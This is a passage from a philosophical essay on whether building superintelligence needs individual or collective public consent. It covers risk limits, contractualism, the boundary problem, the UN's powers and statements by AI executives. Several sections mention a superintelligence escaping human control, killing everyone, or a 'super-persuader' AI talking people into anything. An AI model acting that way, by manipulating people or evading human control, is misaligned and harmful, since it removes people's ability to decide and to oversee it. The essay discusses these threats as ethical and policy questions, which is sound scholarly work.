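The comparison doesn't show whether the 10% is right. Engineers who assess a chemical plant can draw on records of how often valves and tanks have failed, but nobody has such records for superintelligences. Hinton calls estimates like the 10% wild guesses. A guess still matters morally if it is reasonable. Oberdiek judges a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, not by facts that nobody could know, according to the second Jotwell review, which covers his book on risk. But LeCun can say that reasonable people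 should reach a much lower number from the same evidence.

Spreading the risk evenly is also artificial, because most of the danger would probably come in the few years around the machine's arrival, when the annual risk would be far above 0.35%. And the limit applies to one person's chance of dying, so it doesn't account for everyone dying at once. The regulator is stricter about large accidents, and regards a single event that kills 50 people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

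Most importantly, a risk can be within a regulator's limit without the consent of the people exposed to it. Nobody who lives near a British chemical plant voted on the 1 in 10,000 limit, and a plant that meets it may operate over the neighbors' objections. So the objection that developers exceed the limit is directly about safety. It also bears on consent. We excuse drivers and cooks from asking permission partly because the risks they impose are small and ordinary, and on these estimates the developers can't use that excuse.

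The same figure can be used to estimate the cost of paying people in advance for bearing the risk, which Nozick considered as an alternative to paying only the victims. American regulators value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, or about $100 for each 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. At that rate, each person would be owed about $35,000 a year for bearing a risk of 1 in 285. Paying 340 million Americans would cost around $12 trillion a year, more than a third of the country's economic output, and paying people in other countries would add to that.

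### Who has called it an impermissible imposition?

Rost writes that prominent researchers consider it "an impermissible imposition" to build superintelligence without explicit consent from all of humanity. He names Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The phrase is Rost's summary of their views, and it describes Aguirre's better than Yudkowsky's and Soares's.

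*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that a system with more autonomy, generality and intelligence than people would be a second species that we could not understand or predict, and so could not control. It might treat us well, but the future would belong to it. Many of the dangers, including the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if engineers could make AI reliably do what people want. Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI. He allows that people may one day choose to build something more powerful, but thinks they should do so only once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. He also thinks everyone should share in that choice, because otherwise rival companies and countries would make it for them. Rost lists the essay as "Keep the future human: ASI without humanity's consent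 is theft", but the real subtitle is about closing "the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence.

Aguirre's argument is close to the argument from domination, because he objects to living at the mercy of a machine even if it is kind. It is also an argument for collective authorization, since he wants humanity to decide together and doesn't suggest that one person's refusal should stop everyone else.

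Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so on their view consent hardly matters. If they are right, no majority could make it permissible to build one that way, because doing so would kill the people who voted no.

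## Can a consent requirement avoid giving everyone a veto?

Suppose all eight billion people had to agree before anyone built superintelligence. If one person in a million refused, about 8,000 people could each stop the project alone. Some would have good reasons, but others would have misunderstood the question or be holding out for money. Babies can't consent, so the requirement could never be met, and the argument for waiting until people consent would become an argument for never building superintelligence.

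Critics usually illustrate this problem with examples from ordinary life. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, says a rule of actual consent would let you forbid me to drive in your town and let me forbid you to heat your house with coal. He calls the result a "society of stalemates". Drawing on the same point, Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who impose everyday risks on each other can hardly oppose AGI on grounds of duty without hypocrisy.

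A consent requirement faces two objections. The first is that too many acts would need consent, and requiring it only above some threshold of risk would largely answer that. The second is that everyone would have a veto, which a threshold doesn't change. Even if only one act in a century needed everyone's consent, any one person exposed to the risk could still block it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the consent requirement in medicine lets a single non-expert, the patient, overrule the doctors. This is acceptable because a patient who refuses a knee operation leaves only herself with a bad knee. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld 2006) names scale as one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since a doctor typically treats one patient at a time. Someone who vetoed superintelligence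 would be deciding for everyone else too, including people who hoped it would cure them. If those people could in turn veto waiting, neither course would ever have the agreement it needed.

Giving everyone a veto is even harder to defend if people must consent to change as well as to danger. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most people would regard it as aggression to build AGI with a non-trivial chance of ending humanity. A reader's comment on the essay objects that the basic argument would also condemn industrialization, or any technology that changes the world. The objection is right about change alone. A shopkeeper has no right to stop a supermarket from opening across the street, however much it changes his life. If people have a claim to be asked about a transformation of the whole economy, it must be a claim to take part in a common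 decision.

### A fair system of risks

Hansson avoids giving everyone a veto by holding that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that some conditions override it. He finds these conditions by fixing problems in simpler rules. If a risk were acceptable whenever the total benefits outweighed it, a factory could endanger its neighbors as long as customers elsewhere gained enough. If each exposed person had to gain from each particular act, a pedestrian could veto all traffic, because she gains nothing from a stranger's drive to work.

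A person gains from a system in which everybody may drive. She may also gain from a wider exchange, in which she puts up with fumes from a factory whose goods she never buys, and people near another factory put up with fumes from making something she uses. But a society could benefit all its members and still give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class who were only marginally better off than they would be outside it. Hansson therefore also requires fairness. On his view, nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

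The builders of superintelligence could claim that they already belong to such a system, because technological progress has given us vaccines and electric light along with car crashes and pollution. People benefit from that system when gains in many places make up for losses in a few. Hansson explains that this has a limit. A policy of minimizing expected deaths reliably saves lives across thousands of road accidents, but no other cases would offset the losses from a nuclear war. Nothing could offset extinction either, because it would end the system along with its benefits.

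Fairness is a separate difficulty. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for ethically troubling combinations of these roles. The head of an AI company does all three, while the farmer in Malawi bears the risk and has no say in the decision. Developers could improve his position by giving him a binding share of the profits before they switched on a superintelligence.

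Even then, someone would have to judge whether the share was fair. If the developers may judge it, the farmer is as much at their mercy as before. Hansson's rule removes the veto, but a planner could satisfy it without consulting the farmer. The rule is a good test of whether a risk is fair, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to impose one.

### Objections that nobody could reasonably make

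The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, stays closer to consent. Under it, an act is permissible if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person's objection matters, but someone who holds out for a bribe has no reasonable objection and so cannot block the act. People may object only on their own behalf. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) explains that contractualists compare individuals' reasons and refuse to add them up across people.

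Contractualists disagree about whether people should object to a gamble before or after they know how it turned out. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, illustrates the dispute with a case from Johann Frick's work on social risk. A virus will kill a million children unless they all get the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one leg paralyzed for life. Vaccine 2 leaves each child with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying but otherwise protects them completely.

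The "ex post" view judges complaints by how things turn out. The roughly 1,000 children whom Vaccine 2 fails to save have a stronger complaint than children left on crutches by Vaccine 1 would have had, so we should choose Vaccine 1. Most people think that is the wrong answer. The same reasoning could also forbid aviation and bridge building, which brings back the paralysis of giving everyone a veto. The "ex ante" view judges by each child's prospects beforehand. Those are better with Vaccine 2, so nobody can reasonably reject it.

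Scanlon first held the ex post view and later endorsed the ex ante one. But the ex ante view seems to allow a rule that picks a few people at random for painful medical experiments against their will, since each person's chance of selection is tiny and everyone gains from the research. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the choice between the two views as a dilemma. Allowing ex post objections would rule out most public policy, while allowing only ex ante objections makes it hard to say how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

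Neither view gives a steady answer about superintelligence. Suppose building it now carries a 10% risk of extinction. A healthy man of 20 who expects to live another 60 years loses six years of expected life and, for simplicity, gains nothing if all goes well. A woman of 40 has a fatal illness, and a cure would give her 40 more years. Building now gives her a 50% chance of a cure in time if humanity survives, so she gains 0.9 × 0.5 × 40 = 18 years of expected life. Compared one against one, her objection to waiting is three times as strong as his objection to building. Contractualists don't add up complaints, so it makes no difference that billions of people are in his position.

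The answer reverses if people must settle the principle before anyone knows who will fall ill. Her complaint then carries less weight because each person has only a small chance of being in her position, and the 10% risk outweighs it. The answer might also reverse if, as many people believe, exposing someone to a danger is morally worse than failing to rescue them from one.

The 10% figure raises a further problem. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that we should discount a person's complaint only for objective risk, such as the risk in rolling a die, and not for our own ignorance. Much of the 10% reflects our ignorance about whether present methods would produce a system that people could control. If the true chance of disaster is close to 100%, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, then the paper's view implies that each person's complaint should count at nearly full strength, even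 though nobody can prove today that the chance is that high.

Suikkanen's own compromise is to let people object after the event, but to count the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. Developers whose gamble succeeded would then still have to justify the years of danger to everyone. But this too is a way for philosophers to work out what people could object to without having to ask them.

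### Compensation

Compensation looks like the most practical substitute for consent. Victims of risky but useful activities usually get damages, and *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that people often think these activities are permissible partly because the victims are compensated. The paper argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why we owe damages, because on that view someone who loses a gamble that was fair beforehand has no complaint.

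Compensation could work for some of the harm that superintelligence might do. A government could tax AI companies to pay people who lost their jobs, and a firm whose servers an AI attacked could sue. But if an activity is permissible only because its victims can collect damages, that justification fails when the harm is everyone's death. The threat of lawsuits also makes companies careful, but it gives them no reason to avoid a harm that would leave no one alive to sue.

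Developers could instead pay everybody in advance. If people can refuse the deal, each of them has a veto, and the last person to agree could demand almost any price. If they can't refuse, they haven't consented, and somebody else has set the price. Payment may still be a good way to share the gains, which Hansson's fairness condition requires.

### Hypothetical consent

Perhaps developers need only the agreement that informed and reasonable people would give. Hansson objects that reasonable people use different rules for deciding under uncertainty, and he thinks no one has shown that they would all agree. Cautious people try to avoid the worst outcome, so they would reject superintelligence if extinction were a real possibility. Others choose the option with the best average result, so they would accept the risk if the benefits were large enough. If we stipulate that all these hypothetical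 people follow the same rule, that rule determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing.

A more basic objection is that hypothetical consent isn't consent. If my neighbor takes my car because I would have lent it to him, he has still taken it without permission. We let an ambulance crew rely on what an unconscious cyclist would say because he can't answer and will die if they wait. Most people can answer for themselves. Guessing what someone would say makes sense for infants and people with severe dementia, for whom others already decide.

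### From each person to the public

Most advocates of public consent therefore ask for collective authorization, the kind of consent closest to the 2025 Statement's "strong public buy-in". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that quotes the phrase, would have governments act for their citizens. It acknowledges that the treaty would forgo beneficial AI and impose costs on industry. A ban therefore also binds people who never agreed to it, so supporters who demand unanimous consent to build superintelligence would need to explain why banning it requires less.

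Deciding by majority vote would let a majority impose the risk on a minority. If the world voted 60 to 40 to build superintelligence, and children divided as adults did, 3.2 billion people would face a danger that they or their guardians had refused. Outvoted citizens can usually hope to win a later vote, but extinction would rule that out. Legislatures set speed limits knowing that some people will die, and few of us think they need each driver's permission. So the minority would go too far if they said that a majority has no more right to gamble with their lives than six executives have, but their objection is a good reason to demand more than a bare majority.

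Collective authorization preserves much of what made individual consent attractive. Somebody must still explain the danger to the public and ask its permission, and the public can refuse. No single person can stop the project, and no single company can start it. Citizens can also debate which plans to consider, whereas patients can only sign or refuse a form that somebody else has written. Citizens might, for example, want the cures without the superintelligence. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* proposes an alternative of this kind, in which specialized AI tools leave people to set the goals.

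### Technology as a social experiment

In a 1983 textbook on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger compared engineering to an experiment on society. A new technology has effects that no laboratory test reveals, so the people who use it or live near it are in effect experimental subjects, and engineers need their informed consent. Because engineers often can't identify everyone affected, Martin and Schinzinger allowed a group of people with similar interests and exposure to consent on behalf of the rest, provided that engineers have spread the information a rational person would need, in understandable form.

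van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds two faults with this. They don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, each member has a veto, and if a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent. For a really new technology, moreover, the information that a rational person would need may not exist yet. He cites David Collingridge's "control dilemma", which is that a technology is easy to change while nobody knows what it will do, and hard to change once everybody does. A public that waited for full information about superintelligence might get it too late to refuse.

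Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions for trying out a technology on society from the principles behind the rules for medical research (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy, be just). In place of individual consent, he requires approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". He sees that this could lead to a tyranny of the majority, so he also requires that subjects be informed, able to influence how the experiment runs, and able to withdraw. Vulnerable people must get extra protection or a particular benefit, hazards and gains must be shared fairly, and harm must be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

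Superintelligence does badly on this list, even if a parliament approves it. Nobody could withdraw from a world that contained one, or reverse an extinction. Van de Poel also wants developers to be able to stop, and to scale up gradually so that they learn from small failures. OpenAI's proposal to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each new capability threshold takes a similar approach. But gradual scaling works only while each failure is small enough to survive.

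Van de Poel says that his conditions are not a checklist and that stronger moral reasons can override them, so developers could argue that curing most diseases is such a reason. It would have to override several conditions at once, including the ones that protect the people who voted no. Developers who share LeCun's view could also put extinction by AI among the thrilling but unlikely scenarios that Van de Poel complains distract regulators. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. But Eric Drexler, who came up with grey goo, later conceded that it was not very likely, whereas Amodei and others building AI still take the dangers of AI seriously.

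The defensible consent requirement is collective and limited. Nobody may build superintelligence until a body with the right to act for the people exposed to its risks has approved it. That body must be free to refuse and must decide while a refusal can still take effect. Its approval is necessary but not sufficient, because a majority that approved a reckless design or kept the gains for itself would still wrong the people it outvoted. Individual consent remains the right rule for risks that a person can decline alone, such as taking an experimental drug designed by an AI.

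## Who belongs to the public that should decide?

Before a public can approve or refuse superintelligence, somebody has to decide who belongs to that public. A vote can't settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who may vote. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that the people can't decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. In 1983 the political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem.

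*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) uses Northern Ireland as an example. A Unionist might accept a referendum of the whole United Kingdom on Northern Ireland's future. An Irish nationalist would call that electorate rigged, and both could be sincere democrats. The negotiators of the 1998 peace agreement decided that Northern Ireland and the Republic would hold referendums on it, but Great Britain would not.

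Whelan concluded that democratic theory can't settle disputes about boundaries, and that its admirers should claim less for it. Arrhenius replies that democracy is an ideal as well as a method. Majority voting, the method, shouldn't be expected to pick the voters, but people's reason for wanting it can guide the choice. If they want it because everyone should have influence over decisions that shape their lives, they should include everyone whose life the decision will shape.

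### Everyone with something at stake

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the sixth-century law code of the emperor Justinian, that what touches all must be approved by all. They illustrate it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get better weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American supported him, people in the harmed countries would have a strong claim to be heard.

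Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argued that the principle reaches much further than its supporters had noticed. Who is affected by a decision depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. He concluded that the electorate must include everyone any option might affect, which gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. A Latin American friend of Robert Dahl, the political scientist who revived the principle in 1970, suggested half seriously that his people should vote in American elections.

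Including everyone in the world would be awkward for a decision about school buses, but not for one about superintelligence, which could kill or cure people in every country. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* argues that the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the deciding public, is a distraction when thinking about global reform. For the risk of extinction, that is nearly right, because the risk affects everyone.

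The most serious objection is that having a lot at stake doesn't always entitle a person to a vote. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, points out that a job candidate has more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, yet nobody thinks she should sit on it. She can demand that the committee consider her fairly. A company might likewise argue that regulators in Washington should weigh the interests of the farmer in Malawi but needn't give him a vote.

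A selection committee can be impartial because its members aren't applying for the job, and a rejected candidate can apply elsewhere. American voters and regulators would be much less impartial about superintelligence, since their country would probably receive a large share of the profits, jobs and power. Miller accepts that some interests are important enough to give people a right to be included in a decision, and staying alive is plausibly one of them.

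Miller also warns that including people may not help them, because a majority can keep outvoting them. That is a real worry when a small group joins a large electorate, but here the excluded group is about 96% of humanity and would itself be the majority.

### Everyone subject to the rules

Miller prefers a narrower principle, that a government should give a vote to those who are subject to its binding decisions. Laws are backed by force and shape a person's whole life, and a vote gives some protection against domination. He doesn't think this fully solves the boundary problem, since it takes for granted which territory and which issues the government controls.

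Even this narrower idea can reach across borders. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, starts from the premise that a state must justify coercion to everyone it coerces, by letting them take part in the decision. Since a state that guards its border uses force and the threat of it on foreigners, Abizadeh argues that they should have a say in how it controls the border, and concludes that the democratic public is "in principle unbounded". Miller has answered that turning someone away is prevention rather than coercion, because it closes off one option without interfering in the rest of their life.

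If Congress licensed superintelligence, the license wouldn't order a Malawian farmer to do anything, so on a strict reading of Miller's principle he would have no claim to a vote. Danes likewise had no vote on the nuclear plant that Sweden ran across the water from Copenhagen. Sweden closed the plant's last reactor in 2005 after years of Danish protest, but the decision was Sweden's. A worldwide ban would subject developers everywhere to force, so all of them would have a claim to vote on it. It would be very odd to require wider agreement to prevent a risk of extinction than to impose one.

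The reason behind the principle is a better guide here than its wording. Subjects need a vote because they are exposed to somebody else's power. If superintelligence gave its owners, or the system itself, power over everyone, the farmer would become a subject at launch, so a vote could protect him only if he had it beforehand.

### More say for people with more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, think people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This explains why towns decide about their own parks and why nobody else may decide what you believe. On this view, one person, one vote is the right rule for the special case where everyone's stakes are about equal.

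They also prove a theorem about weighting votes by what people have at stake. Let I_i(x) measure how well option x serves person i, and let f be a function that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, person i's vote has weight |f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, x's lead over y is the sum of f(I_i(x)) − f(I_i(y)) over all voters. So x wins exactly when the sum of f(I_i(x)) is higher than the sum of f(I_i(y)), which means a minority with a lot at stake can outvote a majority with little.

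In the earlier example, if developers build superintelligence now at a 10% risk of extinction, the healthy man of 20 loses six expected years and the dying woman of 40 gains 18. Without f, her vote would count three times as much as his. If all voters were like one or the other, building would win if more than a quarter were like her.

Now suppose the risk is 1%. The man loses 0.6 years, the woman gains 19.8, and building wins once about 3% of voters are like her. Whoever sets the weights must choose a probability of extinction, and that choice may settle the result before anyone votes. Officials who knew everyone's stakes could skip the vote and add up the totals. Weighting votes by stakes makes sense when people roughly agree on the facts, but they disagree about the facts that determine these stakes.

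Another worry is that weighting votes by stakes would give the rich more votes because they own more. Angell and Huseby (2020) also favor weighted votes, and in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* they reply that stakes aren't the same as money. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends. They admit that some rich people would still have more influence on some decisions. But with superintelligence, shareholders and farmers both face a chance of dying, and nobody can reliably measure their other stakes, so equal votes are a sensible approximation.

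### What American approval could authorize

Americans are about 4% of humanity, and about 155 million of them voted in the 2024 presidential election. A bare majority of those voters is about 78 million people, or about 1% of everyone alive.

Arrhenius imagines the American government planning an open-air nuclear test. It can hold the test in Nevada, where the fallout will kill Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border in a referendum. If only citizens are entitled to decide, the decision is perfectly democratic.

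Superintelligence is a less extreme case, because Americans would share the danger. That gives them a reason to be careful, but not the right to accept the danger for others. British officials told the American colonists in the 1760s that Parliament represented them even though they elected none of its members, and the colonists rejected that claim.

Miller holds that a democratic decision is appropriate when the people who make it are the people it applies to and the issue is properly theirs to decide. When these conditions aren't met, one can add voters, shrink the area the decision covers, or take the issue off the agenda. Within those limits, American approval could authorize a great deal, such as replacing the country's own civil servants with AI, spending its own taxes on research, or accepting a danger that stayed inside its borders. But American approval alone couldn't authorize a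 system that might kill the other 96% of humanity.

Unlike a decision to build superintelligence, an American vote to ban it at home would expose nobody abroad to a new danger, so Americans wouldn't need permission from other countries. Foreign patients hoping for a cure could object, though not because Americans had put them in danger.

### A vote in the countries that build it

A broader proposal would include every country that hosts a frontier developer. Nearly all of these developers are in the United States and China, which together have about 22% of the world's population. Adding Britain, home of Google DeepMind, and France, home of Mistral, brings the total to about 24%.

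The four countries have about a quarter of the world's people, a much larger share than 4%, but China holds no free national elections, so its approval would come from the Communist Party. Most of the voters who could freely say no would be American. Even if all four held free votes, the countries that stood to gain most would make the decision, and the other three quarters of humanity would bear the risk without a say.

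The host countries have the power to wait, and hardly anyone could object that they lacked the authority to do so. An agreement between the United States and China to hold back their own companies would delay superintelligence nearly everywhere. The two governments can therefore have enough authority to postpone superintelligence without having enough to permit it.

### People who can't vote

The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should vote on their children's behalf. Without proxies, the people with the most years to lose have no vote, though parents might use the extra votes for what they want themselves. A 10% risk of extinction reduces the life expectancy of a ten-year-old with 70 years ahead of her by seven years, and that of a 70-year-old man with ten years left by only one.

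Unborn people can't even have a parent vote on their behalf. Arrhenius's *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) describes democracy's "presentist bias", in which only people now alive vote, although later generations will bear many of the burdens. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* argues that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. The usual argument for this view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive in 2200 would not have existed under a different policy and can't say it made them worse off.

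If humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive in 2200 to complain. That gives us good reason to think the principle can't cover everything that matters about extinction, but little reason to think that ending humanity would wrong nobody. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence doesn't depend on anybody's complaint.

Some governments have appointed officials to represent future generations. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews what public bodies do and makes recommendations. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 and let it lapse five years later. Neither official could veto a decision. An official with a veto over superintelligence might block it for decades, and voters would have trouble showing that the official had misjudged what people not yet born would want. A power to delay decisions and demand public answers would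 be safer than a veto.

Many adults also live under governments that don't let them vote freely. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72% of people lived in autocracies in 2024, though it counts some countries that still hold elections, such as India, as autocracies. If rulers may consent for their people, a dictator can accept a risk of death on behalf of his prisoners, but counting only free countries would exclude most people.

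One way to bypass rulers is to ask people directly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore wants the AI companies to put the same questions to hundreds of millions of users through their chatbots, then hold live online discussions, and finally organize citizens' assemblies and referendums in as many countries as possible. She acknowledges that users aren't a fair sample of humanity and that the models summarizing their answers may distort them. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 models, which found that many had more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with.

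Landemore's defense is that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the constitutions and corrected the exclusion. That is a fair defense of a document people can amend, but it wouldn't excuse leaving people out of a decision nobody can reverse. Her consultation is mostly about what AI should be for and what it should never do, and she doesn't present it as permission to build. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the first round would miss many of the people who have no say through elections.

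### Deciding for the world without a world state

Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle "cries out for" some kind of world government, because so many issues now have worldwide consequences. Most writers on global institutions look for something less than a world government.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane ask when a body such as the World Trade Organization has a right to make rules. They argue that agreement among states isn't enough, since many governments don't represent their people and weak states can hardly refuse. They also think a worldwide democracy isn't available. They propose that an institution must have the ongoing consent of democratic states, not violate basic human rights, and do its job better than any feasible alternative. It must also do what it claims to do and disclose enough for outsiders to challenge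 its goals and results.

An international agency that licensed superintelligence could perhaps meet these conditions. India and Brazil could consent and later withdraw, and North Korea's signature would add nothing to the agency's legitimacy. But the standard suits bodies whose members can correct mistakes such as a bad trade rule. For superintelligence, democratic states would have to be able to refuse in advance.

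It would also help to settle which arguments count. Pettit (2004), in *Two dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, understands democracy as "the empowerment of public reason" rather than the expression of a collective will. Policy debate brings out some considerations that everyone accepts as relevant. When people weigh these differently and can't agree, the same considerations can support a fair way to decide, such as a vote among representatives or an impartial umpire. A Malawian and a Californian could both accept curing malaria as a reason to build superintelligence, but not keeping America ahead of China, at least without a further argument that this would make everyone else safer.

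Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what people with quite different values should all want more of given the prospect of superintelligence, without choosing a theory of legitimacy. Their example of someone exposed to the risk is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness requires that she share in the benefits if things go well. They calculate that 5% of world output could pay everybody $40,000 a year if the economy first grew 50 to 75 times larger.

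The paper gives her a claim to a share but no power to refuse. As Rost observes, it doesn't set conditions that an arrangement must meet. A government could improve on every item in the paper's list while ignoring her opinion.

The paper's advice about procedure is more useful for the argument from consent. Bostrom and colleagues want decision-makers with wisdom and technical understanding, and rules that can adapt as circumstances change. They also want a capacity for rapid global decisions, because treaties take years and superintelligence might arrive sooner. But they would accept, as an alternative, a capacity to slow development until slower procedures can keep up. Anyone who thinks the public must agree has to prefer that alternative, since no one can consult eight billion people in a few weeks.

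They also describe a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Once such systems existed, a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was acceptable, unless perhaps she had a capable AI adviser of her own. If a company built its system before asking the public, even enthusiastic approval might mean very little.

The electorate might also change. If digital minds gained the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. Societies would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who could pay for copies buy elections. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a voter who made a copy might have to split her vote with it. Humans don't have to settle these questions before deciding whether to build superintelligence, but they are another reason to make that decision before digital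 minds can vote.

### What the United Nations could decide

The United Nations is the only body in which nearly every country has a seat. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which reports on the evidence without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can license or forbid a system.

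Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can recommend that states stop building superintelligence, but it can't order them to. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote there as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so either could block an order restraining it. If the Council permitted superintelligence, the permission would come from a body of 15 governments, five of which have permanent seats because of how the Second World War ended.

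As of late 2026, nothing in the UN process could consent to superintelligence on humanity's behalf, but the UN could legitimately do several smaller things. The panel could establish what people would be consenting to. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether a state may let its companies endanger everyone else, as it asked in 1994 whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The Assembly could also convene the global citizens' assembly that is the last step in Landemore's proposal. She thinks the UN is the natural host because companies would then not own a process they had started. She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which governments face some consequences for violating.

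The Assembly could also call for a treaty, which would bind only the states that joined. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. When it took effect in 2021, no nuclear-armed country had signed it.

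## May private companies decide to build superintelligence on their own?

The United Nations can't order anyone to stop building superintelligence, and Congress has passed no law on it, so for now the heads of a few companies are deciding whether it gets built. In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast on November 16, 2025, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei that nobody had voted for such a massive change to society. Amodei said he couldn't agree more, and that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one, no one, honestly no one."

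Amodei's answer doesn't prove much by itself, because nobody elected the head of Toyota either, and Toyota doesn't need a vote to design an engine. Cooper was complaining about change, but change alone doesn't give people a right to refuse. If it did, shopkeepers could have stopped supermarkets from opening. The case against the AI companies has to be that this decision is different because it could kill everyone, it couldn't be reversed, and most of the people at risk can neither avoid the danger nor remove the executives who chose it.

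### What executives have promised

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he weren't involved himself, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls the plan a lie, because OpenAI's directors are Altman, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a few others with similar careers. "Lie" is too strong for a plan that was never carried out, but ten years later the public has still not elected anyone to govern OpenAI.

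OpenAI made a stronger commitment in its statement of November 30, 2026, which lists Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as authors. The company said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its own future. It also said that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, and it left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. So the public may help decide how far to go, but OpenAI would still judge whether a particular system gave up human control. Altman seems to understand the worry about companies like his. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), he said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it or if a single person or company ended up with too much power.

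In a second CBS interview, in September 2026, Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would do so "to the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. When she asked whether he meant handing over the company, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", and said it would take years.

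The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes that exchange in his newsletter, Obsolete, and points out that Amodei also thinks "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2027. In that case, a joint government body that takes years to set up would come too late to decide anything. Lovely found the same pattern in a February interview, in which Amodei said that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Amodei said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow.

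### How to build it, but never whether

Lovely mainly argues that the companies ask people how they would adjust AI systems but never whether those systems should exist. Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution but remained free to ignore them, and he calls the exercise little more than market research. He thinks a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build a technology meant to replace human labor.

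Shortly before Thanksgiving 2026, Amodei denied a report that he wanted humanity to surrender decisions to AI, and said he had always wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern it. Lovely replied with a list of questions, including whether any country's public would choose to let AI systems improve themselves. Another question quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who has written that capitalism built on economies of scale is anti-democratic by nature, and that AI is too because it needs so much capital. Amodei hadn't answered when Lovely published.

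Lovely is sure that no public would vote for this, but he gives no evidence for that prediction in the essay. His argument would still hold even if most people were in favor, since the companies would have started without asking them.

He also compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to the idea that governments should have a say in their use. The comparison is reasonable for a system that its makers think could kill everyone, though not for today's chatbots, which are not weapons. Congress gave the federal government a monopoly on the material for nuclear bombs in 1946, and when it let companies build reactors in 1954, it required them to get a license.

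### Domination and private government

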